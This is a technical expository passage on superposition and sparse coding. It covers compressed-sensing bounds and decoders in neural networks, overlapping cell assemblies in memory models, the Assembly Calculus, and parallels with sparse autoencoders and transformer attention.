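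### How many dimensions sparse features need

Compressed sensing starts from a known set of directions and an observed activity vector, and concerns when a decoder can recover the feature values. Write n for the number of features, k for the largest number active at once and m for the number of dimensions. If the directions are suitable, exact recovery is possible when m is at least a constant times

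k ln(n/k)

The number of dimensions needed grows much faster with the number of active features than with the number of possible features. With 10,000 possible features and 20 active, n/k is 500, its natural logarithm is about 6.2, and the formula gives about 124 dimensions before the constant. Raising the number of possible features to 100,000 increases this only to about 170, while keeping it at 10,000 and doubling the number of active features to 40 increases it to about 221.

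The logarithm comes from counting patterns. The required width grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of patterns the decoder has to distinguish. There are about 4 × 10⁶¹ ways to choose 20 features from 10,000, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 142, not far from 124.

The constant depends on the decoder and on what counts as success, so the formula is better as a unit of measurement than as a precise boundary. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) uses it this way, in simulations with widths from one-fifth to five times the formula's value. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) plots the formula, without constants, for the widths of real models. One is a LLaMA language model with 6.7 billion parameters, whose 4,096-dimensional layers would be wide enough for about 400 active features out of ten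 million.

The standard decoder is *basis pursuit*. It selects the list of feature values with the smallest total, ignoring signs, among those that would produce the observed activity. The example of three directions set 120 degrees apart shows how this differs from a ReLU. When two of the features were present, each with value 1, the ReLU returned both at half strength. The lists (1, 1, 0), (1.5, 1.5, 0.5) and (2, 2, 1) all produce the same activity, because adding equal amounts of all three features doesn't change it. If negative values are not allowed, basis pursuit returns the first list, which has the smallest total and is correct. If they are allowed, it returns (0, 0, −1), whose total is only 1. When all three features are present with value 1, however, the activity is zero and basis pursuit returns (0, 0, 0). No decoder could do better, because the activity is also zero when no features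 are present.

### Why the decoder matters

Shi and colleagues work through an even smaller case, with two features in one dimension. Each feature is either 0 or 1, and the single activity is

h = f₁ − f₂

A decoder with two ReLUs reads positive values of h as the first feature and negative values as the second. It fails only when both features are present, because they cancel. If each is independently present 1 per cent of the time, both are present on one input in 10,000, and the decoder accounts for about 99 per cent of the variance of each feature.

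The best linear decoder accounts for half, no matter how rare the features are. Its estimate of the first feature must be proportional to h. The estimate is about ½ when only the first feature is present, and about −½ when only the second is present, although the correct value is then zero. A steeper slope would improve the first estimate but worsen the second.

A linear decoder can do well in a wider layer, but how well depends on whether it has to work for all inputs or only typical ones. Suppose the feature directions are random unit vectors in m dimensions. The dot product of two of them is then typically about 1/√m in size, and equally likely to be positive or negative. If 20 of the 10,000 features are active at value 1, their interference in any one reading partly cancels and is typically about √(20/m). In 1,000 dimensions this is 0.14, and a decoder that counts a feature as present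 when its reading exceeds ½ will produce about two false alarms among the 9,980 absent features. In 124 dimensions the typical interference is 0.4, which produces about a thousand false alarms. Basis pursuit is useful in this range, where a simple reading along each direction produces too many false alarms to work.

Vompa (2026) turned this reasoning into a guarantee in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*. If the directions are random, then for any particular set of k active features, a width proportional to k log n is enough for every reading to be nearly right with high probability. In the running example, about 2,300 dimensions give a 99 per cent chance that all 10,000 readings are within ½ of their true values, if there is no other noise.

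The requirement is much stricter if one linear map has to work for every possible set of 20 features. In some sets, the feature directions all lean the same way relative to a given reading, so their interference adds up instead of partly cancelling. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, proved that the width must then grow almost as the square of k. Random directions meet the requirement at a width proportional to k² log n. For the running example, the constants in their proof give about 74,000 dimensions, although 10,000 would be enough to give every feature its own. For a million features the figure is about 103,000, so the guarantee offers substantial compression only when there are very many features.

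Garg and colleagues' lower bound covers every linear map. The table of how strongly each reading responds to each feature should be close to 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. But a narrow layer limits the table's rank, and a low-rank table with a diagonal near 1 must have some large entries off the diagonal. Any large enough group of features therefore contains a pair that interferes. Garg and colleagues use a theorem about graphs to show that there are enough of these pairs that some reading has at least 2k interfering features. At least k of those features push the reading in the same direction, and activating those k makes it wrong.

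This bound still holds if we add a bias and a ReLU. A ReLU never reverses the order of two readings, so if an input without the feature gives a higher reading than an input with it, no threshold can separate them. This is consistent with the two-feature example, where the ReLU decoder was nearly perfect on average but failed whenever both features were present. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* finds the same difference between typical and worst-case performance for a ReLU decoder that has to identify the active features. With well-spread directions, the decoder succeeds for almost all random sets of up to about m/log n features, but it succeeds for every set only when the sets contain up to about √m features.

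The typical case seems more relevant to trained networks, which need to do well on the inputs they usually receive, but features in text do not occur in random sets. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which often occur together and may have similar directions. Their interference then helps a decoder, but may mislead it on a text about Christmas in July.

Garg and colleagues also show that "the direction of a feature" is ambiguous, because it can mean the direction the feature adds to the activity (its writing direction) or the direction a decoder uses to read it (its reading direction). Suppose that "cat" adds (1, 0) to the activity and "happy" adds (0.6, 0.8), so their writing directions overlap a good deal. Reading "cat" along (1, −0.75) still gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", while reading "happy" along (0, 1.25) gives 1 for "happy" and 0 for "cat". Interference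 is low because each feature's reading direction is perpendicular to the other's writing direction. In extreme constructions, a feature's own reading and writing directions can be almost perpendicular.

If all the directions have length close to one, the writing and reading directions nearly coincide. Otherwise, a researcher has to say which one a proposed feature is. Changing a network's behaviour requires the writing direction, while detecting the feature requires the reading direction. Neuroscientists face the same choice when they describe an assembly by the cells that fire or by the synapses through which another cell responds to them.

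### Decoders that neurons and transformer layers could implement

A single cortical neuron or MLP neuron is approximately a linear decoder with a threshold, so the results on linear decoding apply to it.

Estimates from recordings of concept cells indicate that a randomly chosen concept shares about 0.23 per cent of another concept's neurons, and a closely associated one shares about 4 per cent. If a receiving cell had equal connections to every neuron in one assembly, each unrelated concept that was active would supply about 0.23 per cent of the assembly's full input, and each associated one about 4 per cent. Interference alone would reach half of the full input only if more than 200 unrelated concepts, or about 12 associated ones, were active at once. This calculation leaves out noise and the variation between pairs, and experimenters have not identified such a receiving cell. Still, it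 suggests that these assemblies overlap so little that the brain could separate them without anything like basis pursuit.

One unit alone could not read a denser code, but a group of units can correct one another's readings. In the example with three directions and two active features, each active feature's first reading is ½, because the other feature reduces it by half of that other feature's value. A correction adds half of the other feature's current estimate to the first reading, which gives ¾. Repeating the correction gives ⅞, then 15⁄16, and the estimates approach the correct value of 1. Where directions overlap positively, the correction subtracts instead of adding.

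Cortical circuits have the components needed for sparse coding. In some models, the input excites each cell, cells with overlapping patterns inhibit one another, and a threshold keeps weakly driven cells silent. Early models had implausible learning rules, because changing a synapse required information about the receptive fields of distant neurons. Later models learned from local activity alone. This makes sparse coding feasible for the cortex, but the same wiring could also control overall activity.

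MLP neurons in one layer cannot correct one another, but a later layer can correct what an earlier one wrote to the residual stream. Vompa cites a proof by Liu and colleagues that transformers can carry out iterative sparse decoding. The proof shows only that suitable weights exist, and Vompa describes the link to real language models as speculative. If trained models work this way, they could pack features too densely for a linear probe to read. A probe's failure to find a feature is therefore weak evidence that the feature is absent. A standard sparse autoencoder would also have trouble reading such densely packed features, because it computes its latents with one linear map and a threshold.

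The number of neurons in a layer also limits how many features it can read out separately, whatever directions represent them. As Garg and colleagues note, a layer with a few thousand neurons makes only a few thousand readings. It cannot extract millions of features one by one, even if each is readable, so it must be doing something other than extracting every feature individually.

### Storing features and computing with them

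A layer also has to compute new features from old ones, such as "chemistry text in French" from "French text" and "chemistry". Adler and Shavit (2024) proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that computing features can take far more neurons than storing them. They studied networks that compute many logical ANDs at once, each active only if both of its inputs are, with both inputs and outputs in superposition. Storing n features, a few of them active at a time, takes a number of neurons proportional to log n, but computing n such features takes at least about √(n log n) neurons. A network with m neurons can therefore compute at most about m²/log m features, although it could store a number that grows exponentially with m.

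The argument is easiest to follow when a network only has to pass n inputs to n outputs in a prescribed order. There are n! possible orders, and each needs a different setting of the weights. Specifying the order of a million features takes about 18.5 million bits. If every weight held one bit, a single square matrix would need at least 4,300 neurons on each side. The weights need this much capacity because they have to store the entire table of connections, whereas the activity only has to represent the few features present at a given time. Adler and Shavit extend the result to networks that make mistakes on some of their inputs.

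They also constructed a network that comes close to the limit, using about √n log n neurons to compute every AND without error when at most two inputs are active. Allowing k active inputs multiplies the number of neurons by a factor that includes k2ᵏ, so simultaneous activity increases the requirements of this construction even more than those of storage.

The lower bound applies to an architecture that can compute *any* list of ANDs with suitable weights. Shi and colleagues stress that one particular function may need far fewer neurons. Brains and language models compute particular functions, and many of these probably have regularities that could allow a shorter description. The bound is best understood as a limit on how much unstructured knowledge a network can apply. It also suggests that parameter count is a better guide to that capacity than neuron count.

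Interference also makes computation harder, because any left over from one layer becomes part of the input to the next. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compares two published solutions. Hänni and colleagues alternate layers that compute with layers that correct errors, which lets a network of width m imitate a circuit about m^1.5 units wide. Adler and Shavit's network applies a threshold after each stage and reaches nearly m². For m = 4,096, ignoring logarithmic factors, these widths are about 260,000 and 17 million. The two constructions perform different tasks, so thresholding may not explain the whole gap. Memory networks with overlapping assemblies also have to remove such errors, which they do by letting activity settle into a stored pattern.

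According to Shi and colleagues, Hänni and colleagues also showed that a sufficiently wide layer with suitably random weights makes every pairwise AND linearly readable to a good approximation, without any training. A decoder that finds a combination such as "object A during recall" in a population of neurons, biological or artificial, may therefore have found something that random mixing would also provide. A researcher needs to compare the network with a random one to show that it learned the combination, and needs to intervene on the network to show that it uses the combination.

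### Compression and expansion

In the fly's smell system, about 50 input channels feed about 2,000 neurons called Kenyon cells, of which only a small fraction fire for any one odour. This code is sparse and overlapping, but it has about 40 times as many dimensions as the input. If the features are the signals in the 50 channels, there are more than enough Kenyon cells to represent them without superposition.

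Expanding 50 channels to 2,000 cells makes similar odours easier to separate because each cell has a threshold. The threshold makes each cell respond to particular combinations of channels, so similar odours activate more distinct sets of cells, and a downstream neuron can separate them with a simple weighted sum. A purely linear map would leave the activity in a 50-dimensional subspace. Mixed selectivity in the prefrontal cortex also makes activity patterns easier to separate with a weighted sum.

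Beyeler and colleagues also note that about a million optic nerve fibres feed more than 100 million neurons in the primary visual cortex, and that the input fibres of the cerebellum spread to about 100 times as many granule cells. Sparse coding with more patterns than input dimensions fits this anatomy well, because each pattern can have its own cell.

The label still depends on what counts as a feature. If every distinguishable odour is a feature, 2,000 cells can represent far more features than they have dimensions. But compressed sensing concerns features whose effects add when they occur together, and telling odours apart when only one is present at a time is an easier problem.

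Brains also compress information. Around 100 million photoreceptors in the eye feed the million fibres of the optic nerve, and the pathways from the cortex to the basal ganglia converge by a factor of between 10 and 10,000. These bottlenecks are more natural places to look for superposition than the fly's Kenyon cells or the visual cortex, but a bottleneck doesn't prove that superposition occurs. Neighbouring points in an image usually have similar brightness, so the optic nerve can leave out redundant information and still carry most of what matters, without packing independent features into shared dimensions.

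A transformer alternates between wide and narrow representations. Its MLP layers are typically several times wider than the residual stream, which receives their output. Superposition is most plausible in the residual stream because it has to carry everything that later layers might need. Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to expand the activity again, similar to the expansion from the optic nerve to the visual cortex.

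### Which assumptions researchers have checked

The guarantees hold if few features are active at once, their effects add, and their directions are spread far enough apart. Researchers have tested some of these conditions more thoroughly than others, and mostly in artificial networks.

Sparsity is the hardest to measure directly, because counting active features requires a list of features. The 0.23 per cent figure for concept cells is the share of *neurons* that respond to one concept, not the number of concepts active together, which is the k in the formulas. In language models, researchers often choose k themselves when training a sparse autoencoder, so its value is not independent evidence of how many features the model uses.

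There is some direct evidence that effects add. Klindt and colleagues gave a vision transformer an image of an elephant, an image of a pink ball and an image of both. The sum of the activity for the separate images closely resembled the activity for the combined image. Across a small sample of ten such simple scenes, the resemblance was well above a baseline in the network's activity but not in the pixels. They also point out that a pure sum would lose which color belongs to which shape, because "blue" + "triangle" + "red" + "square" is the same whether the triangle is blue or red. To represent this, a network needs some other scheme or features for the combinations, which would greatly increase the number of features.

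Neurons in the inferior temporal cortex average their responses to two objects. This differs from addition only in scale, since an average is half the sum, and Vompa notes that rescaling the whole activity vector changes signal and interference by the same factor. Transformers also rescale their activity. In the brain, averaging makes the signal harder to read because some noise does not shrink with it. The simplest theorems leave out this noise.

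Well-spread directions are easy to obtain in theory, because random directions are usually well spread. Checking whether this holds for a real network requires knowing its feature directions, and there are reasons to doubt that they look random. Related features in language models often have similar directions. Patterns of raw firing can only overlap positively, whereas random directions overlap negatively as often as positively.

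Compressed sensing also assumes the directions are known, but researchers have to estimate them from activity. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) studied when there is a single correct set of features. Their proof assumes that a sparse set of features describes the activity exactly, and that the inputs cover every combination of those features richly enough. Under those conditions, any smaller set that also describes the activity exactly must use at least twice as many features on some inputs. They give the informal example of someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word saves space until there is a tree without a sidewalk, which takes an extra word for the missing sidewalk to describe.

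Peng and colleagues tested the theory indirectly, through its consequences, because real text does not contain every combination of features. If such features exist, small sparse autoencoders should find the most common ones and larger autoencoders should keep them. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on two models that turn text into vectors. In autoencoders with roughly 4,000 latents, about 70 per cent of the latents had matches in all five larger sizes. Autoencoders trained on different kinds of text shared 26 to 59 per cent of their latents, compared with at most 15 per cent for directions found by principal component analysis, which does not look for sparsity.

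These results are evidence against the view that the latents are mostly arbitrary products of dictionary size and training data. However, autoencoders that share a design could also share its mistakes, so their dictionaries could agree with each other without matching the model.

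## Simulated memory networks in which assemblies overlap

In the mathematics of superposition, overlap is a drawback of representing many things in few dimensions, but it has another role in simulations of memory. Neurons that respond to two associated concepts could link them, so that a postcard of a place brings back the friend who was there. For this to work, the two assemblies have to share enough neurons for one to influence the other, but not so many that they become a single assembly. A modeller can set the overlap directly and observe what the network recalls.

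### How much sharing links two concepts

Gastaldi and colleagues studied an attractor network, in which neurons excite one another until their activity settles into one of several stable patterns. Each concept is stored as a pattern in which a random fraction γ of the N neurons is active. For each concept, connections are stronger between two neurons that both belong to its pattern and slightly weaker between a neuron that belongs and one that doesn't. These strengths are set directly to match the outcome of Hebb's rule, without simulating the learning.

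To follow recall, they measured the similarity between the current activity and a concept:

m = Σⱼ (ξⱼ − γ) rⱼ / (Nγ(1 − γ) r_max)

Here rⱼ is the firing rate of neuron j, r_max is the highest possible rate, and ξⱼ is 1 if the neuron belongs to the concept and 0 if it doesn't. The similarity is 1 when the concept's neurons fire at the highest rate and all others are silent, and 0 when the whole network is silent.

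When γ is small, the input a neuron receives from the network is, in suitable units, almost exactly the sum of the similarities of the concepts it belongs to. Suppose the network has recalled concept 1, and a fraction c of its neurons also belong to concept 2. The similarity is then 1 for concept 1 and about c for concept 2, so neurons that belong only to concept 2 receive an input of about c. If c is above their firing threshold, they start to fire, which raises the similarity to concept 2 and activates the rest of its assembly.

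The threshold in the basic version was 0.25, which puts the limit on sharing at about 25 per cent. Gastaldi and colleagues calculated a lower limit, 22 per cent, because their neurons had a soft threshold and could fire slightly below it. Below this limit, the network has four stable states: rest, concept 1, concept 2 and both together. Above it, the two single-concept states disappear, and stimulating either concept always recalls both.

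The number of shared neurons is γcN. In the example of a million neurons, where each concept has 2,300, the measured overlap between associated concepts is about 100 neurons, well below the limit of about 500 at which they would merge. The limit hardly depends on how many other memories the network stores, but it depends strongly on how the neurons respond to input, which nobody has measured for this purpose in the human medial temporal lobe. With values from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, the limit rises to 34 per cent.

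In the basic version, two unrelated concepts can be active together, so joint recall doesn't need shared neurons. This changed when Gastaldi and colleagues added inhibition in proportion to the network's total activity. They set the threshold to zero and the inhibition strength to 0.5, so one active assembly lowers every neuron's input by 0.5. When concept 1 is active, a neuron that belongs only to concept 2 receives c − 0.5, where c is the fraction of neurons the two concepts share. The neuron fires if c is above one half, and separate recall failed at 50 per cent sharing, as this predicts.

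When both assemblies are active, the total activity is 2 − c times that of one assembly, because the shared neurons count only once. Inhibition is then 1 − c/2. A neuron that belongs to only one assembly receives an input of 1 from it, so its net input is c/2. At chance overlap, this is close to zero and the joint state is not stable. Gastaldi and colleagues found that joint recall required the assemblies to share at least 5 per cent of their neurons, or 115 neurons in the example.

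The 5 per cent minimum applies to one particular strength of inhibition, and chance overlap is enough when inhibition is weaker, so its closeness to the 4 to 5 per cent cited for associated concepts in people may be a coincidence. The threshold and its steepness also differed between the two versions, so inhibition alone doesn't account for the rise from 22 to 50 per cent. The more robust result is that two concepts can be recalled separately or together within a range of overlaps, and the values measured in people plausibly fall within that range.

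### Chains of association

The same network moves from one memory to the next if it also has inhibition that rises and falls rhythmically, as activity in the hippocampus does, and neurons that become harder to excite after they have been firing. When inhibition is strong, the network can pass through a state in which the old and new assemblies are both weakly active. When inhibition falls again, the new assembly has the advantage because the old one's neurons are harder to excite.

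Gastaldi and colleagues ran this version with 10,000 neurons and 20 neurons per concept. When concepts shared 20 per cent of their neurons, the network moved from one concept to another and eventually entered a cycle. At chance overlap, these transitions broke down. This is unsurprising because two random sets of 20 neurons out of 10,000 share 0.04 neurons on average, so most pairs share none. Earlier models of this kind relied on chance overlap, but they used 10 per cent of the neurons for each memory.

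The effects of several overlaps can also combine. In another simulation, the assembly for person A shared neurons with the assemblies for two other people, B and C, and two cities, Barcelona and Pisa. Barcelona's assembly also overlapped with B's, and Pisa's with C's. When B and C both received a weak, ambiguous input, activating A did not favour either of them, but adding Barcelona recalled B and adding Pisa recalled C. Overlap in this network biases recall, and other evidence can add to that bias, but activating one memory does not automatically recall another that overlaps with it.

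How a group of concepts shares neurons matters, as well as how many it shares. Gastaldi and colleagues compared three ways to build groups with the same pairwise overlap. In the two hierarchical methods, each concept in a group drew on a common "parent" set of neurons. The third method required only that each pair share the right number of neurons. Only the third matched recordings of 4,066 human neurons, which include a sizeable number that respond to five or more concepts. This suggests associations in this part of the brain don't follow a tree of categories.

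All of these overlaps were put in by hand, so the simulations show what overlap could do in a network of this kind. Experiments that silence the cells two memories share test more directly what overlap does in a brain.

The simple neurons of the attractor network are another reason for caution. Kopsick, Kilgore and colleagues (2024), in *Formation and retrieval of cell assemblies*, simulated mouse CA3, a region of the hippocampus, with 84,053 spiking neurons of eight types and 176 million connections. They trained the network on three patterns of 275 neurons each, then stimulated half of a pattern and measured how well the network restored the rest. Recall changed very little as the overlap between patterns rose to 20 per cent, and some recall remained even at 50 per cent. But the activity became less specific to the right assembly as overlap grew, so a score that measured only how much of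 the pattern came back would have missed part of the damage. Because the network stored only three patterns, the test also provides little evidence about overlap in a network that stores many.

### Do the angles between features carry meaning?

The memory models raise the possibility that some of the overlap between features in a transformer is useful and not only harmful. Overlap in the two systems can be measured on the same scale, because for two assemblies of equal size, the fraction of shared neurons is the cosine of the angle between their patterns. Sharing of 4 per cent corresponds to an angle of about 88 degrees, and the 22 per cent at which concepts merged corresponds to 77 degrees, so even associated concepts have nearly perpendicular patterns.

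Such a small overlap stands out in a sparse code. In the example with a million neurons, random pairs of assemblies share about 5 neurons and rarely more than a dozen, so a pair that shares 100 is clearly not random. In a transformer layer with 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.016, and about one pair in 200 reaches 0.04 by chance. An association as weak as the one between two concept-cell assemblies would not stand out from these chance values, so meaningful angles would have to be further from 90 degrees.

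Many features in language models probably overlap as assemblies do, since related features often have similar directions. The effect of this similarity is less clear. Suppose that "December" and "Christmas" have directions with a cosine of 0.3, and that a later neuron responds when the activation's component along "Christmas" exceeds 0.5. A text that activates "December" with strength 1 already supplies 0.3, so only another 0.2 is needed. This is close to what happened with Barcelona and Pisa. However, in an attractor network with too much overlap, the small component can grow by itself into the full "Christmas" pattern, which can't happen within a transformer layer because its neurons don't excite one another.

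"Poodle" and "terrier" might also have similar directions because both contain a "dog" direction, rather than because two separate features are linked. Features that often occur together might also end up close because the interference between them does little harm. Angles could match human judgements of relatedness under any of these explanations, so a match would not show that the angles have a function. To show that, a researcher would have to change an angle while leaving the rest of the representation intact, and find that the model's associations change too.

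### Learning tends to remove overlap or spread it

Useful overlap also has to survive continued learning. Manz and Memmesheimer (2023), in *Purely STDP-based assembly dynamics*, simulated networks in which spike timing changes the connections between neurons. In one setting, the connection between two neurons strengthens when they spike within about 20 milliseconds of each other and weakens when their spikes are further apart. Weakening outweighs strengthening overall, so neurons that fire independently gradually disconnect.

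This rule creates assemblies and also limits their size. In a small assembly, one neuron's spike quickly leads to another's, so most of the related spikes are close together in time. In a larger assembly, spikes also influence one another through long chains of neurons, which makes their timing less precise. Eventually the rule weakens connections more than it strengthens them, and the assembly stops growing. Many earlier models needed a separate mechanism to stop this growth, which rescaled connections much faster than experiments have found in real neurons.

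Overlapping assemblies were often unstable in these networks. Assemblies well below their natural size tended to merge. Manz and Memmesheimer suggest that shared neurons make the two assemblies fire together, which recruits more shared neurons, and so on. When the assemblies were near their natural size, the shared neurons tended to drop out of one of them, probably because a neuron with input from two assemblies fires more often, which weakens its connections under this rule.

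In one stable exception, every neuron belonged to exactly two assemblies. The network had 190 neurons and 20 assemblies of 19 neurons, and each pair of assemblies shared one neuron, about 5 per cent of each assembly. Without overlap, the same assemblies would have needed 380 neurons. The arrangement lasted for a million seconds of simulated time, or more than 11 days.

The 5 per cent is again close to the figure for associated concepts, but in this network *every* pair of assemblies shares a neuron, so the overlap can't indicate which concepts belong together. It does save neurons, as superposition does. Manz and Memmesheimer started the simulation with this arrangement in place, and they leave open whether a network could learn it, or could keep the uneven pattern of overlaps found in people.

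### The Assembly Calculus

The models so far store and recall assemblies. The Assembly Calculus, which Christos Papadimitriou and colleagues introduced in 2020, is an attempt to compute with them, using a small programming language whose basic data are assemblies. The language runs on a simplified brain, which *Assemblies of Neurons Learn to Classify Well-Separated Distributions* (Dabagia, Papadimitriou and Vempala, 2021) describes as a set of areas with n neurons each. Within an area, any neuron connects to any other with probability p, and some pairs of areas are also randomly connected. Every connection starts with a strength of 1.

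At each time step, every neuron adds up the strengths of its connections from the neurons that fired one step earlier. Only the k neurons with the largest totals in each area then fire, a rule called *k-cap* that stands in for inhibition. If one neuron fires and a neuron it connects to fires at the next step, that connection strengthens by a factor of 1 + β. A slower process rescales each neuron's incoming connections to stop them from growing forever.

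The most basic command is *projection*, which creates a counterpart of an existing assembly in another area. Dabagia and colleagues consider it realistic for an area to have ten million neurons, with 10,000 firing at a time, a connection probability of one in a thousand and a β of 0.1. With these values, a neuron in the target area has an average of 10 connections from the assembly. Some have more by chance, and the 10,000 that fire in response to the assembly have about 21 or more. Their connections from the assembly become 10 per cent stronger.

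The assembly fires again, but now the neurons that have just fired in the target area also excite one another. Neurons that have many connections from both sources replace some of them. When a neuron fires, the connections that excited it grow stronger, so fewer neurons are replaced at each step, and the area settles on a fixed group of 10,000. This group has dense, strong internal connections, as Hebb proposed, and fires whenever the original assembly does. Its wiring results from random connections and a simple learning rule.

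Dabagia and colleagues proved that an assembly can also form from varied examples. Each class has a core of k input neurons, and each example activates every core neuron with probability r. After a few examples, a new example from the class will, with high probability, activate all but a fraction e^(−kpr) of the class's assembly. With r = 0.9 and the realistic values of k and p, that fraction is about one neuron in 8,000. Assemblies for different classes stay distinguishable if the classes are far enough apart.

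Two random assemblies in such an area share about 10 of their 10,000 neurons. Assemblies with similar inputs are likely to overlap more, and the theory mostly treats this as a danger. *Computation with Sequences in a Model of the Brain* (2023), which extends the calculus to assemblies that fire one after another, proves that the overlap between the elements of a sequence stays limited, so that strengthening one transition doesn't disturb the others. Superposition theory treats overlap between features in much the same way.

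### Parsing, word learning and speech

The best-known application is a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. It has one area for the lexicon and others for roles such as subject, verb and object. Each word comes with an assembly and a set of commands that open and close the connections between areas. When the parser reads "dogs", for example, the word's assembly projects into the subject area. The links that remain at the end of the sentence form its grammatical tree.

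*Center-Embedding and Constituency in the Brain* (Mitropolsky, Ejaz and colleagues, 2022) extended the parser to handle phrases and clauses inside other clauses, as in "dogs, when they are angry, chase cats". To resume the outer sentence, the parser returns to the start of that sentence and quickly reactivates the assemblies it has already formed. It gave the right structure for all 40 test sentences on phrases and all 20 on embedded clauses. However, the researchers wrote these small test sets themselves and gave the parser the words' assemblies and grammatical commands in advance. The result therefore shows that assemblies can carry out a known procedure, but not that they would discover it.

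*Simulated Language Acquisition in a Biologically Realistic Model of the Brain* (Mitropolsky and Papadimitriou, 2025) describes a later system that does learn some of this. The system received two-word sentences such as "dog jumps" while assemblies for the sight of a dog and the action of jumping were active. It had two empty areas for words, one with strong connections from vision and the other from the motor system. Across sentences containing "dog", the sight of a dog was always present but the action changed, so a stable assembly for "dog" formed only in the area with strong visual input. About ten sentences per word were enough to separate nouns from verbs and link each word to its meaning.

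That is impressively little data, but much of the answer was built into the wiring, which separated objects from actions before the network received its first sentence. The assemblies for the sounds of words were also there from the start.

Real speech is a harder test because it doesn't arrive as ready-made symbols. Adelson, Sethu and Dang (2026), in *Beyond Deep Learning*, converted recordings into patterns of active and inactive input neurons. To find boundaries between sounds, they used an area in which neurons become less likely to fire again after firing. A change in the sound then replaces much of the active assembly, and the fraction of neurons replaced serves as the boundary signal. The method works without training any connections. On 20 recorded sentences, it scored 0.69 out of 1 for boundaries between speech sounds and 0.61 for boundaries between words, on a measure that combines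 missed boundaries and false alarms. Both scores used the best detection threshold for each sentence, chosen after the fact, and a fixed threshold lowered them by 0.05 to 0.10.

The system used trained connections to recognise the sounds. It correctly identified 47.5 per cent of segments from 39 classes of speech sound and 45.1 per cent of spoken words from a set of ten, where guessing would give 2.6 and 10 per cent. This accuracy is well below that of established deep learning systems. The experiment is also a poor test of overlapping assemblies, because each class had its own area and so could not interfere with the others, whereas superposition involves interference within a shared population. The activity was not especially sparse either, since about a third of the neurons in the areas for speech sounds fired at once.

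Adelson and colleagues also had to deal with assemblies merging. They note that plain Hebbian learning can cause this over time, because it never directly weakens a connection from a neuron that was silent when its target fired. They used a rule that does weaken such connections.

### The k-winners rule and TopK autoencoders

The k-cap rule resembles TopK, a common design for sparse autoencoders. A TopK autoencoder calculates a value for every latent, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. It then rebuilds the layer's activity from those k latents. In both systems, only k units can be active at once, so whether a unit is active depends on how strongly the others respond.

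But the k winners in the Assembly Calculus together represent one word or object, whereas each winner in a TopK autoencoder is an estimate of a separate feature. If k is 50, the brain model has one active assembly of 50 neurons, and the autoencoder has 50 active features for that input. The autoencoder's latents correspond to the list of feature values f, and the neurons of an assembly are closer to the activity h.

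The training also differs, because an autoencoder adjusts all its weights to reduce the error in rebuilding the activity, while an assembly strengthens connections that were just used and has nothing to rebuild. Winners in a k-cap area also excite one another at the next step, so a partial pattern can recover, whereas the latents of a standard autoencoder have no such connections. The likeness therefore doesn't support the idea that latents are assemblies, but the two rules do share a weakness. Both always produce k winners, even if the input is pure noise, so a sparse response is not evidence that the input had any structure.

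### Attention as an associative memory

Transformers have a closer relative of the attractor network in their attention layers. The physicist John Hopfield described a network in 1982 that stores patterns in symmetric connections and moves from a damaged pattern to the nearest stored one. Gastaldi and colleagues' model belongs to this family. In 2020 Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues studied a version with continuous values, often called a modern Hopfield network, which updates its state q by the rule

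q_new = X softmax(βXᵀq)

The columns of X are the stored patterns. The product Xᵀq measures how well each pattern matches the current state q, and the softmax function turns these matches into positive weights that add up to 1. The new state is the weighted average of the patterns. A larger β gives more weight to the best match.

Overlap has much the same effect here as in the attractor network. If two stored patterns of length one have a cosine of 0.5 and recall starts at the first, an update with β = 10 puts 99.3 per cent of the weight on the first pattern and stays close to it. With β = 1, the weights are 62 and 38 per cent, and repeated updates lead to the average of the two patterns. Two patterns with cosine s can be recalled separately only if β(1 − s) is greater than 2, so at β = 10 they merge once s reaches 0.8.

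In attention, each token produces a query, a key and a value, which are all lists of numbers. A token's query corresponds to q, and the keys of the tokens it can attend to correspond to the stored patterns. The weights come from the same softmax, with β equal to one divided by the square root of the number of entries in a key. The output is a weighted average of the values instead of the keys, so attention retrieves something associated with the matching pattern. A standard attention layer also performs only one update, instead of repeating it until the state settles.

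The mathematical match is exact, but it reveals little about features. The stored patterns are the keys of the tokens in the current text, so a five-token sentence provides at most five, and the next sentence provides new ones. By contrast, the model learns a feature such as "French text" in training and can use it in any text. One key may contain many features, and the formula doesn't separate them. The match also holds for a transformer with random, untrained weights, so it can't be evidence about what a model learned in training. It gives a good account of how a token retrieves information from other tokens, but not of how that information is represented.

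### Two meanings of "superposition"

Some neuroscientists use the word "superposition" differently from interpretability researchers. Garagnani (2024), in *On the ability of standard and brain-constrained deep neural networks*, uses it to mean holding two or more items active at the same time while keeping them distinct, as people do when they imagine an apple and a car. Superposition in the interpretability sense concerns the number of features, so a layer could have it even if only one feature were ever active at a time. Conversely, a network with plenty of room for every item can hold several active at once without superposition in the interpretability sense.

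Garagnani argues that networks with Hebbian learning can hold several items in this way and that standard deep networks can't. To support this, he simulated six connected areas modelled on the cortex, each with 625 excitatory cells, and trained them on 12 pairs of input patterns. A separate assembly formed for each pair, and any two assemblies shared less than 5 per cent of their cells across a wide range of membership criteria. In his example, he stimulated a second assembly while the first was already active without any input. Both were then active, and the first was hardly disturbed. When the stimulation stopped, the second faded and the first continued.

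The network kept two items distinct while one of them had outside support, but in this example it didn't hold both in memory by itself. It also had far more cells than items, so there was no superposition in the interpretability sense. The simulation therefore couldn't show whether Hebbian learning works with superposition.

Garagnani's case against standard deep networks rests on an argument about vectors; he did not simulate such a network for comparison. He argues that these networks represent items as overlapping patterns over the same units. Any sum of two patterns could also have come from infinitely many other pairs of non-perpendicular vectors, so the original items would be impossible to recover.

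This is true of arbitrary vectors, but the same argument would rule out Garagnani's own nearly separate assemblies, because any vector is also the sum of infinitely many pairs of perpendicular vectors. Recovery is possible in either case because the decoder only has to choose among the patterns the network uses. Compressed sensing shows that it can often do so when those patterns overlap, provided that few are active at once.

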